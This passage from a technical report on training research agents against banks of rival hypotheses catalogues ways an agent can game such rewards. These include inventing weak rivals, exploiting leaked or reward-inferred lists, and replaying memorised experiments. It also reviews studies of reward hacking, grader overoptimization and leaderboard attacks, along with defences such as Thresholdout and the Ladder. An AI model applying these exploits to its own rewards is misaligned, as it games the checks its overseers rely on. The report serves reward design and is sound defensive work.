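The table compares four ways of dividing the work between the agent and the bank. In the first, the agent writes the rivals' names, predictions and weights. A prompt in *LLM-IDEA* (2026), for example, has one agent name the alternatives, give them probabilities that add up to 1, and attack its own hypothesis with the strongest alternative it can construct. In the second, the bank supplies only the names, and the agent writes the predictions and weights. In the third, the bank supplies the names and weights, and the agent writes the predictions. In the fourth, the bank or someone acting for it supplies all three. The table assumes that the agent always chooses the question, its own hypothesis and the experiment, and that every listed rival counts in proportion to its weight.

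| Exploit | Agent writes everything | Bank supplies names | Agent writes only the predictions | Bank supplies names, predictions and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a weak rival | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Ignore a close rival | Open | Open, by giving it no weight | Closed | Closed |
| Misstate a rival's predictions | Open | Open | Open | Closed, unless the agent can mislead whoever writes them |
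| Exploit a discredited rival | Open | Open | Open if the agent can make the rival seem to fit past data | Closed if the weights follow the data |
| Collect extra credit for near-duplicates | Open | Open | Closed if the designer groups them | Closed if the designer groups them |
| Repeat a settled distinction | Open | Open | Closed if a program updates the weights | Closed if a program updates the weights |
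| Choose a question with weak rivals | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Put forward a weak hypothesis or misstate its predictions | Open | Open | Open | Open |

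## How do the fixed rivals become known to the agent, and what does that change?

The agent may learn which rivals are in the bank by reading the source papers in training, seeing the rivals in its prompt, finding the papers by searching, or working out the rivals from its rewards. This knowledge makes several of these exploits easier, because the agent can look for questions on which the bank is weak or experiments that take advantage of duplicates in the bank.

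It is reasonable for the agent to know the published rivals. Any competent scientist testing A would know about L and what it predicts, and an agent that didn't would choose experiment 2 only by luck. The knowledge does harm when the agent repeats a known experiment as if it had designed it, guesses the right answer from how someone composed the list, or prepares only for the rivals on the list.

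### Papers the agent read in training

A language model was probably trained on much of what goes into a bank of published rivals. It may have memorized L, along with the experiments people ran to test it and their results. Suppose experiment 2 is an analysis of a public dataset, and a paper already reports a "yes" answer. Running the analysis again would reveal nothing new, but a program that starts from equal weights would still reward the agent with 0.067 bits for it.

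If experiment 2 is a laboratory test, repeating it does have value, because after one "yes" a second run has an expected gain of 0.062 bits, nearly as much as the first. But recalling a published design earns as much as devising a new one, so training may improve the agent's recall rather than its ability to design experiments. The risk is greater if the designer rewards actual results instead of expected gains, because the agent can then pick experiments it remembers changing people's minds. Weights that follow the published evidence wouldn't solve this, because they don't show whether the agent designed an experiment or remembered it.

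Telling a model to ignore what it has read works only partly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) asked three models to predict the outcomes of past events using only what people knew at an earlier date. The researchers split each model's explanation into claims, estimated how much each claim influenced the prediction, and checked when the information first became public. When the models had no search tool, between 1.0% and 5.2% of their reasoning, weighted by influence, used later information. On questions settled after the models' training ended, the figure was 0.2% to 0.6%. These percentages could be too low, since a model may rely on a memory it doesn't mention.

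### Rivals shown in the prompt

An agent that sees the list of rivals doesn't have to remember them. In *SCIGAME* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues measured how much a list can help. They took 20 classical scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. They made an altered version of each, for example by changing an exponent or making two inputs interact. A simulator followed either the real or the altered version, and the agent had to predict the output for inputs it hadn't tried.

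In half of the tasks, the agent received a formula containing both versions, with an unknown setting that determined which one applied. In effect, it had two candidates, one of which was certainly true. In the other half, it received no candidates. The agent worked with no data, with fixed observations it hadn't chosen, or with experiments of its own.

The list made a great difference at the start. With candidates, GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of the tasks on the recent relations after one experiment, whether the relation was real or altered. Without candidates, its success rate stayed near zero for the first two experiments, and on altered relations it reached only 30.6% after eight. One exact measurement is usually enough to choose between two known formulas, but finding a formula from scratch takes many more.

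The table gives the percentage of GPT-6 Astra's runs in which its predictions were accurate enough to pass. In the rows for its own experiments, it could run any number of them.

| | Candidates, real version | Candidates, altered version | No candidates, real version | No candidates, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical laws, no data | 98.3% | 0% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Classical laws, four preset observations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
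| Classical laws, own experiments | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Recent relations, no data | 25.0% | 8.3% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Recent relations, four preset observations | 77.8% | 72.2% | 90.3% | 41.7% |
| Recent relations, own experiments | 97.2% | 95.8% | 100% | 98.6% |

With enough experiments, GPT-6 Astra did just as well without the list of candidates, though successful runs on altered recent relations mostly needed between 9 and 64 experiments. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra never caught up, passing 62.5% of the time on those relations with the list and 5.6% without it. A list therefore saves effort for a strong agent and can lead a weaker one to answers it wouldn't have found otherwise.

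GPT-6 Astra also made accurate predictions more often than it found the exact formula. On the altered recent relations without candidates, it passed in 98.6% of runs but found the exact formula in only 16.7%. With candidates, it found the formula in 44.4%. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit flexible curves to the data instead of looking for a physical explanation.

The rows without data show the effect of memory. When GPT-6 Astra saw a familiar law beside an altered version, it almost always chose the familiar one, so it was right in nearly every case where the familiar law was correct and wrong in nearly every case where the altered one was. Without data, GPT-5.5 gave the altered classical law in 31.7% of the runs where that was the right answer, while none of the other eight models did so in more than 1.7%. It may have reasoned that nobody would print a famous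 law next to an odd variant unless the variant mattered. That is only a guess, but an agent could infer an answer from the make-up of a list in this way.

The list of rivals in SciGame reveals nearly as much as a list could. One of the two candidates is always correct, and the simulators have no measurement noise. In real research, a bank of rivals may not contain the right explanation, and measurements seldom separate two explanations in one attempt. An agent trained only on lists that contain the right explanation might learn to accept whichever one survives, which would be a bad habit in research. The tasks are mostly from physics, and each figure in the table is based on 60 or 72 runs, so small differences between cells mean little.

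### Preparing only for the listed rivals

A list can do harm even if it gives away no answers. Suppose the bank contains only L, but the agent could also think of an unlisted explanation, U. U makes the same prediction as A in experiment 2 but not in experiment 4.

| | A predicts "yes" | L predicts "yes" | U predicts "yes" | Gain for A against L | Gain for A against U | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
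| Experiment 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.067 bits | 0 | 0.033 bits |
| Experiment 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.030 bits | 0.067 bits | 0.048 bits |

An agent that knows L is the only rival in the bank will choose experiment 2, which can't distinguish A from U. If it thinks L and U are equally likely to be the rival in the bank, it will choose experiment 4, which partly separates A from both. Hiding the list therefore changes the agent's choice here without changing the bank. This helps only if the agent can think of U, because an agent that can think only of L will choose experiment 2 whether or not the list is hidden.

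### Rivals found by searching

Looking up rivals is ordinary research, and an agent that finds the best defence of L should be able to test A more severely. Searching becomes a problem when the design depends on the agent not finding something, such as a result published after a certain date.

Date filters are a weak defence against leaks of later information. When Zhang and colleagues gave their models a search tool restricted to earlier pages, later information still made up 16.7% to 18.5% of the influential reasoning on questions the models couldn't have memorised. Some pages carry the wrong date, and others have been edited since publication. Checking each claim separately and having the model try again without those that failed reduced this share to between 2.7% and 4.2%. On older questions, where the models could also have memorised later information, the same procedure cut the share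 by 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Blocking the papers behind a bank presents similar difficulties, because reviews, news stories and later papers may describe the same explanations. Letting the agent read the bank's own file is more serious, because it will learn the predictions and weights as well as the names, and can look for mistakes to exploit, such as a 0.10 that should have been 0.85. Hiding the file doesn't deprive the agent of any scientific knowledge.

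### Rivals revealed by the reward

An agent that has never seen the bank can infer part of it from the reward. Suppose the agent's hypothesis predicts "yes" with probability 0.70, and the agent knows that the bank uses one rival, weighted equally with its own hypothesis. If the experiment earns 0.067 bits, the rival's probability for "yes" must be either 0.40 or about 0.93. The agent may be able to tell which by running a second experiment where it has some idea of what the rival would predict, and it can learn much more from repeated scoring.

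This knowledge is less useful to a scientist than what the agent could learn from a paper, because it consists of the numbers someone assigned to L without the reasons for them. It mainly helps the agent find experiments that the bank overvalues. If a designer hides the list but reports exact scores, the scores still reveal part of it.

### Measuring what the agent remembers

Comparing an agent's performance on material from before and after its training cutoff can mislead as a test for leakage from training, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were all settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. Training data goes out of date, so a model will usually do better on events just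 after its cutoff than on events a year later, even if nothing leaked.

They prove that scoring more questions can't solve this, because forecasts and outcomes alone don't show how well the model would have done without leakage. The tester needs an outside reference, such as the exact training cutoff date. Real knowledge should fade gradually for questions after that date, while memorised answers should stop abruptly, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff suggests leakage. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss some if news of an outcome took time to enter the training data.

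The other reference is a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. Its scores show how much performance changes over time without leakage. Its knowledge has to go out of date in the same way as the tested model's, because a second model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge will make the leakage look larger than it is.

Zhang and Stadie also calculate why a small leak matters. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a probability of 0.6, and the event happens. The squared error is $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$. If a faint memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the error falls to 0.04. In general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes

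$$w(2-w)$$

of the squared error. Half the leaked information therefore produces three quarters of the benefit, and $w = 0.3$ produces 51% of it. The formula assumes that the memory always pulls towards the truth. It also shows that leakage matters most on surprising outcomes, since an honest forecaster would already have had little error on the others.

To check their methods, the researchers planted leaked information in one of two otherwise matching models. The methods detected the leak, estimated larger effects when the researchers had planted more, and found nothing in the other model. In leading commercial models, the researchers found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models whose simple before-and-after gaps had looked suspicious.

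Their formula is for forecasts scored by squared error, so the 75% doesn't carry over to a discrimination reward. The planting method, however, would work well for a bank. A designer could train one copy of an agent on documents describing the bank's rivals, train another without them, and compare the experiments the two choose. If the informed copy chose better experiments even when they were judged against rivals outside the bank, the documents would have made it more competent. If its experiments were better only against the bank's rivals, it would have been tailoring them to the test.

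### When an agent names a rival it has not seen

An agent may also name a withheld rival without having seen it. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that reads AI papers and proposes research problems and hypotheses. Choi gave it only papers dated up to 1 January 2026, about ten days after the release of the language model it used, and then searched later papers for the same ideas. An AI judge found a match for 40 of the 103 hypotheses. If a withheld bank contained those later ideas, an observer might wrongly suspect a leak when the agent named so many of them.

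The count of 40 matches depends on the papers' dates, and some were probably wrong. For 13 of the matches, the source recorded when a journal or conference published the paper, which may have been months after it first appeared online. Counting only papers with a known first public date leaves 27 matches out of 103. The step that checked whether each hypothesis was new also let in papers that were too recent. When a source gave only the year, the program assumed 1 January, so papers from later in 2026 passed the date filter and affected the results for eight hypotheses. A bank's freeze date could fail in the same way.

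Choi also ran the system with the freeze date moved back to June 2024, when the model could have memorised some of the later papers. In that run, 44 of 87 hypotheses (51%) matched later papers, up from 39% in the first run. But the second run had about 27 months of later papers to match, compared with about eight for the first, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of memory.

The judge matched only 1 of the 103 hypotheses to papers on unrelated topics, so it wasn't accepting everything. But a match with a later paper doesn't show that a hypothesis was original. The system's own reviewers had labelled 21 hypotheses as already existing, and 12 of those appeared in later papers, compared with 24 of the 71 labelled new. That difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if busy fields keep producing papers on the same ideas.

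Vague ideas are easier to match too. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for five ideas at a time and checked them against papers from the following months. Given summaries of earlier work, the small Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 94.9% of tests and GPT-4.1 in 75.6%. But the Qwen2.5 models wrote broader forecasts, and the researchers couldn't establish how much of the advantage this explained. They also warn that a model given only old papers may still have trained on newer ones. Before treating a match as evidence of leakage, a designer should ask how specific it is. Reproducing an unusual prediction from L's bank entry would be much more suspicious than naming the general idea behind L, which means little.

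### Google's Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

People can struggle to agree on what an AI system already knew even when they all know what it was given. The best-known example is a test of Google's Co-Scientist, a group of language models that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

The test concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage typically has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that injects the DNA into a cell. Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which make their own capsids but need a phage's tail to spread. A team at Imperial College London had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species and wanted to know how they had got there. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* that infected cells release capsids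 without tails, which can attach to tails from phages that infect other species. The tail determines which bacteria the combined particle can enter.

Before publishing their experimental finding, the team put the question to Co-Scientist. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the finding that cf-PICIs hijack tails from diverse phages to reach more hosts. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had held back the result because of a pending patent, so the system couldn't have read it.

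Critics pointed to an earlier paper from the same group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which had already reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails from phages. Co-Scientist's material included this paper. José Penadés, who co-led the Imperial work, has agreed that everything was already published in separate pieces and that the system put them together.

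The 2023 paper lacked an important step because the researchers then thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The new finding was that the capsids could leave the cell and pick up tails outside, including tails from phages of other species. Co-Scientist went beyond the 2023 paper in proposing that cf-PICIs use diverse tails, but the paper had already described them taking tails from phages. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, say that the system proposed the mechanism independently. That is fair if it means the system hadn't seen the answer, though it had seen most of the parts of the mechanism.

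The choice of material may also have helped. Horizons reports that the models received the researchers' question, introduction and list of references. Someone who already knows the answer will tend, even without meaning to, to write an introduction that leads to it and cite the papers that turned out to matter. A cleaner test would use an introduction and references from before the team found the answer, and would repeat the question without the 2023 paper.

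The Imperial team chose this question because it had already worked out the answer, so the case can't show how often the system's hypotheses are right. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist quoted by Horizons, called Google's study "more of a showcase paper" and said other scientists couldn't easily repeat it without working with Google.

An agent that combines published clues to reach a rival withheld in the bank has done something useful. But if the person who wrote the background material that the designer gives the agent also knew what was in the bank, the clues may point to its entries more clearly than the literature does, in which case less of the agent's success comes from its own reasoning than it seems.

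### New papers, altered laws and withheld lists

Building the bank from papers published after the agent's training cutoff keeps those papers out of its memory. In SciGame, GPT-6 Astra chose the real version without data 98.3% of the time for classical laws but 25.0% of the time for recent relations. Memory is the most likely reason for most of that drop, though the recent relations may also be harder. Zhao and colleagues required both the journal date and the first preprint date to fall after the cutoff, which avoids some of Choi's problems with dates.

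The protection doesn't last, because the next model may have trained on those papers. It also fails if the agent can search the web. A bank limited to a few months of papers would omit almost every established rival, and the rivals it did include would have received little criticism. Recent papers are therefore better for testing whether an agent relies on memory than for filling the whole bank.

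Altered laws stay useful for longer because no paper contains the right answer. Comparing an agent's results on real and altered laws also shows how much it relies on prior knowledge. With four preset observations and no candidates, GPT-6 Astra passed every time on real classical laws and 20% of the time on altered ones. However, a designer can alter a simulator but not a cell or a patient. An agent rewarded mainly on altered laws might also learn to distrust well-tested laws that are reasonable to rely on in the real world. If the designer always alters laws in a few standard ways, the agent could learn those alterations instead.

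Withholding the list addresses a different problem by giving the agent a reason to consider rivals that may or may not be in the bank, as in the choice between experiments 2 and 4. It doesn't and shouldn't stop the agent from remembering L or guessing that any sensible bank would include it. The designer can let the agent read everything published about L and conceal only whether L counts towards the score and with what numbers. Without that access, an agent that has never heard of L would lose reward and have no way to learn why.

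None of these remedies stops an agent from repeating a published experiment. To prevent that, the designer needs a record of the experiments people have already run, so that a program can detect a repeat and determine whether to credit it as a replication.

### When the agent already knows every rival

When the agent writes its own rivals, there is no list to leak, but most of the problems remain. The agent may have read the papers, so it can write down L from memory and propose a published test of A against L. Using only recent papers doesn't help, because the agent isn't drawing its rivals from a bank.

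An agent that writes its own rival hypotheses also knows far more about them than it could learn about a fixed set from most leaks. In SciGame's tasks with self-chosen experiments, for example, the agent had to state at least two hypotheses, give each a confidence, and predict each experiment's result under each hypothesis before seeing the result. SciGame scored the final predictions against the simulator, so weak alternatives brought no reward by themselves. Under a discrimination reward, weak alternatives could bring reward, and the agent would know exactly how much each would bring before proposing an experiment.

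If a bank leaks, a designer can sometimes fix it by replacing the entries and hiding the new ones, but can't hide a list from the agent that wrote it. When the agent didn't know whether L or U was in the bank, it had a reason to run experiment 4. An agent that writes its own list can leave out U and run experiment 2 instead.

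## What happens when an agent is rewarded many times against the same rivals?

Even when the bank of rivals is hidden from the agent, each reward carries a little information about it, and training builds that information into the agent's habits. Over time, the agent may score better against this bank without designing better experiments. Improvement that appears on a repeatedly used test but not on fresh cases is called adaptive overfitting.

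The example with the unlisted rival U shows how it could start. A bank containing only L gives too much reward to experiment 2, which can't distinguish A from U, and too little to experiment 4, which partly can. An agent that tries both kinds of experiment thousands of times will drift towards experiment 2 without ever working out why it earns more reward.

No published study appears to have measured adaptive overfitting to a bank of rival hypotheses. The evidence comes from calculations, theorems about reused test data, and experiments with other kinds of repeated scoring.

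### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 experimental plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true quality plus a quirk, which is the amount by which this particular bank of rivals overrates or underrates the plan. If quality and quirk are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, in units of the standard deviation of true quality. The best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 4.6 units above average. On average, half of that is quirk, so the winning plan's true quality is only about 2.3 units above average.

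With other variances, the share of the rise that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}+\sigma^2_{\text{quirk}}},$$

a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for any score made of true quality plus independent noise of this kind.

| Standard deviation of the quirks | Rise in score | True quality | Quirk |
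|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 (20%) |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 (50%) |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 (80%) |

A noisier bank therefore produces a higher winning score and a worse plan. But the winner is still better than average in every row, and under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality. Trying more plans leads the designer to overestimate the winner's quality, but it doesn't make the plans worse. If quality falls as the score rises, there must be another cause, such as the agent learning a shortcut that earns reward at the expense of quality.

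The calculation treats the 1,000 quirks as independent. Similar experiments will share quirks, so 1,000 real plans may amount to far fewer separate attempts.

Scoring the agent on many questions helps, because quirks that differ between questions tend to cancel out. If the agent applies the same method of designing experiments to ten questions with independent quirks, the variance of the average quirk falls to a tenth, and the quirk's share of the rise drops from 50% to 9%. Quirks common to every question don't cancel, so if half of the quirk's variance came from one model that writes all the rivals' predictions, adding questions would never reduce the quirk's share below a third.

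### How scores give away a hidden test

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much a contestant in a machine-learning competition can learn from scores alone. Contestants submit answers to a test whose correct answers are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on part of it. In the attack the paper describes, a contestant submits many random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each item.

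The lists contain no knowledge, but the vote combines many small, lucky agreements with the hidden answers. By a standard approximation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden answers would produce a final entry scoring about 61% on those answers and 50% on any others. Reinforcement learning also tries variations and keeps whatever scored well, though it isn't a deliberate attack.

A bank of rivals can contain less information than a leaderboard of that size. Ten rivals with predictions for ten experiments each, written to two decimal places, amount to fewer than 700 bits, and a training run can easily involve thousands of rewards. Training would extract the information much less efficiently than an attacker would, but a designer shouldn't assume that the bank contains too much for the agent to learn.

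### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Statisticians have designed ways to answer many queries about hidden test data without revealing the data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one called Thresholdout. The analyst has some training data, and only a program can see a separate holdout set. When the analyst asks for a figure such as a model's accuracy, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold (about 0.01, say, plus random noise), the program returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

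For a given accuracy, the permitted number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a limit of quadratically many bad hypotheses, so doubling the data allows up to about four times as many queries that overfit. The constants in the proof are very conservative. The theorem requires about 17 million examples to give 1,000 answers accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten queries that overfit.

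Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It compares each new submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so contestants can't learn from small fluctuations. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, its error is at most of the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas publishing exact scores lets an attacker create an error of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

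| Feedback | How the permitted number of queries grows with the sample, for a given error |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, against a deliberate attack | In proportion to the sample |
| Thresholdout | Exponentially, with a separate limit on queries that overfit |
| Ladder | Exponentially, but only the best score so far is guaranteed |

The Ladder's protection also weakens when one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the sample size needed to keep error at a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A designer who trains many copies of an agent should therefore have them all share one Ladder.

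Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and tell the agent only whether it has beaten its best score. They allow 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, so the feedback consists only of which submissions were improvements. The possible error at improvement $j$ is

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of possible feedback histories and $\delta_j$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so $N_1=1$, but by the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 test cases and 95% confidence overall, the error is at most 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

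### Does a bank of rivals meet the assumptions?

These guarantees assume that the test cases are independent random draws from the population of interest. Ten rivals for one question don't meet that description. Someone selected them, some may be versions of the same idea, and one model may have written all their predictions. The usable sample is the number of questions, and even 500 questions may count as far fewer if they come from one field and share many of the same rivals. The same formula gives these limits for smaller samples:

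| Independent questions | Possible error at the first improvement | Possible error at the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | No useful limit |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The reward for a yes/no experiment lies between 0 and 1 bit, so these errors are in bits. Against L, experiment 2 is better than experiment 1 by only 0.063 bits. Even with 1,000 questions, an average advantage of that size would be smaller than the possible error at the seventh improvement. Actual errors would probably be smaller than the formula gives, because it allows for rewards spread from 0 to 1 bit and most honest gains in the example are below 0.1 bits.

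Dwork and colleagues also prove that, however the data arose, an analyst who has received $k$ bits of feedback is at most $2^k$ times as likely to get a misleading result as they would be on a fresh test. With thousands of test cases, the chance on a fresh test may be one in a billion, so the limit stays low even after many bits. If a small bank would mislead the designer about 1% of new plans, seven bits raise the limit above 100%.

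Even if the bank held thousands of independent questions, the guarantees would cover only new questions whose rivals are collected in the same way, and not explanations like U that the collection method misses.

### Where repeated use has done little harm

The theorems describe the worst case, and experience with reused tests has often been better. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy was lower on the new images, but most of the improvements on the old ones carried over. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter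 Optimization* (2025) found none in about 60% of the runs it analysed, in which programs had tuned the settings of machine-learning models.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that people who use a test only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than the last behave much as they would under the Ladder. Another possible reason is that contestants submit similar models, so many submissions count as only a few separate attempts. An agent's plans may also be similar to each other, but these tests typically had thousands of cases, and few banks of rivals will have that many.

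Research agents have also overfitted less than one might expect. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, most of which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. The agents' improvements carried over to fresh data. On all eight datasets, agents told only whether they had beaten their best score did as well as agents given exact scores, or slightly better.

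The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise their score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) investigated why agents in Kaggle-style competitions often do better on validation data than on the final test. Earlier work had found that choosing each final entry by its test score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The team set aside a fixed set of examples, hid the answers, and had an outside program score the agent's work. With this setup, the agent's average percentile against human contestants rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents reported their own scores on validation splits that could change, the average stayed at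 about 56.

Choosing the final entry with the repeatedly used examples worked almost as well as choosing it with examples the search had never used. The team therefore blames most of the earlier problem on noisy, inconsistent scoring rather than memorisation, though it warns that overfitting could appear as agents get more computing power. These agents searched for good solutions during a run without any updates to the underlying model. Flaws in the scoring matter more when a model is trained on its rewards.

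### Where it has done real harm

Gao and colleagues measured that pressure. They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and then optimised a language model against each imitation. At first, the language model's scores from both the large model and the imitation rose. Eventually the large model's score began to fall while the imitation's kept rising. Independent noise of the kind in the 1,000-plan example couldn't have caused this. Imitations trained on more comparisons held up better. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law relating the outcome to the amount of data, so a designer can't use their results to calculate how many questions a bank needs.

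*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing training method to a bank of published rivals. Language models extracted research goals from papers and wrote a rubric for each goal, a list of ten things a good plan should include. A model then learned to write research plans without seeing the rubrics. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan, and the reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words. The machine-learning part of the dataset had 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper.

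Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. They preferred the plans by a similar margin for soundness, which included checking competing hypotheses, but found them less feasible. A model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it had learned more than how to satisfy one set of rubrics.

But after about 120 training steps, the frozen grader's scores kept rising while those of a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose as fast. The team used the version from step 100. Both graders had the rubrics, so the difference came from the weaker grader's mistakes rather than from anything missing in the rubrics. A bank with thousands of questions would have the same weakness if one model wrote all the rivals' predictions.

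*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates grader errors from gaps in the rubric. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited items that three stronger models all rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Even with the stronger grader, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, apparently because the rubrics mostly gave credit for what an answer included. Similarly, perfect predictions for L wouldn't give an agent any reason to test U.

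These results are probably a better guide to training against a bank than the image and Kaggle results, because here a model learns from its rewards and the judge stays the same. But most of the models were small, and rubrics measure whether a plan contains something, not how well an experiment separates hypotheses.

### Fixed and changing lists

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed rubric with one in which a random selection of items was ignored at each training step. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using a cheap judge for the rewards. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one also graded the models' answers to questions from a different source.

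With the full science rubric, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. When the program ignored about half the rubric's items, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Ignoring items therefore made the fall smaller, but most of it remained. In medicine the benefit was smaller, about two points on average late in training, and ignoring 60% of the items was slightly worse than ignoring none. The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences may be chance.

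Dropping items at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If a rubric states the same requirement $r$ times and the program drops each item independently with probability $f$, the chance that all the copies disappear is only $f^r$. With three versions of S in a bank and a 50% chance of dropping each, at least one would remain 87.5% of the time. Dropping the three as a group would remove them all half the time. In the experiments, dropping similar items as a group worked better than dropping them separately.

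A more basic limit is that random dropping can't correct an error shared by every rival in the bank. If they all make experiment 2 look too good, every random selection will too. Yang and colleagues show that, before rescaling, random dropping leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only adds noise, which is largest when an answer's advantage depends on a single item. Rotating the same ten rivals can make training rely less on any one of them, but it doesn't add new ones.

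Adding new items can correct such errors. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that writes new negative rules during training when it detects the model exploiting the old ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such rubrics respond only to behaviour the model has already shown, and that writing them becomes part of the training process. They can also require more calls to the judge. The method in *EvoRubrics* (2026), which develops the rubrics and the model together, needs about 80 calls, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric.

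### What a designer can do

Withholding some questions from training is the most useful precaution, because it shows when the agent is overfitting. If the reward keeps rising while the score on withheld questions falls, the designer can go back to an earlier version of the agent. Withholding some rivals for the same question is a weaker check, but it could show that an agent does well against L but badly against U. Neither check will detect a gap that the withheld material shares with the rest of the bank.

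Withheld questions also become less reliable with repeated use. If a designer tests the agent on them every 20 steps for 600 steps and keeps the best of the 30 versions, that version's score will probably be a little too high because it was selected for scoring well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoid this by using one set of examples to guide the search, another to choose the final entry, and a third to measure the result. A designer with few questions may not have enough for all three sets.

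Coarse feedback gives the agent less information per reward, but rounding the scores is enough only if the steps are large. Blum and Hardt's attack works when scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.016 for 4,000 cases but 0.1 for 100 questions. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 bits would turn 0.067 and 0.084 into the same reward and 0.030 into zero. One-bit feedback worked for Bertran and colleagues because the agents' successful changes had effects large enough to detect, but an agent learning to make small improvements in its experiments might get almost no useful feedback.

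Rotating the rivals has little downside if the bank has enough of them. The designer should score all the plans being compared in one training step against the same selection of rivals, as Yang and colleagues did. Otherwise a plan could score higher just because it was tested against S while a better one was tested against L.

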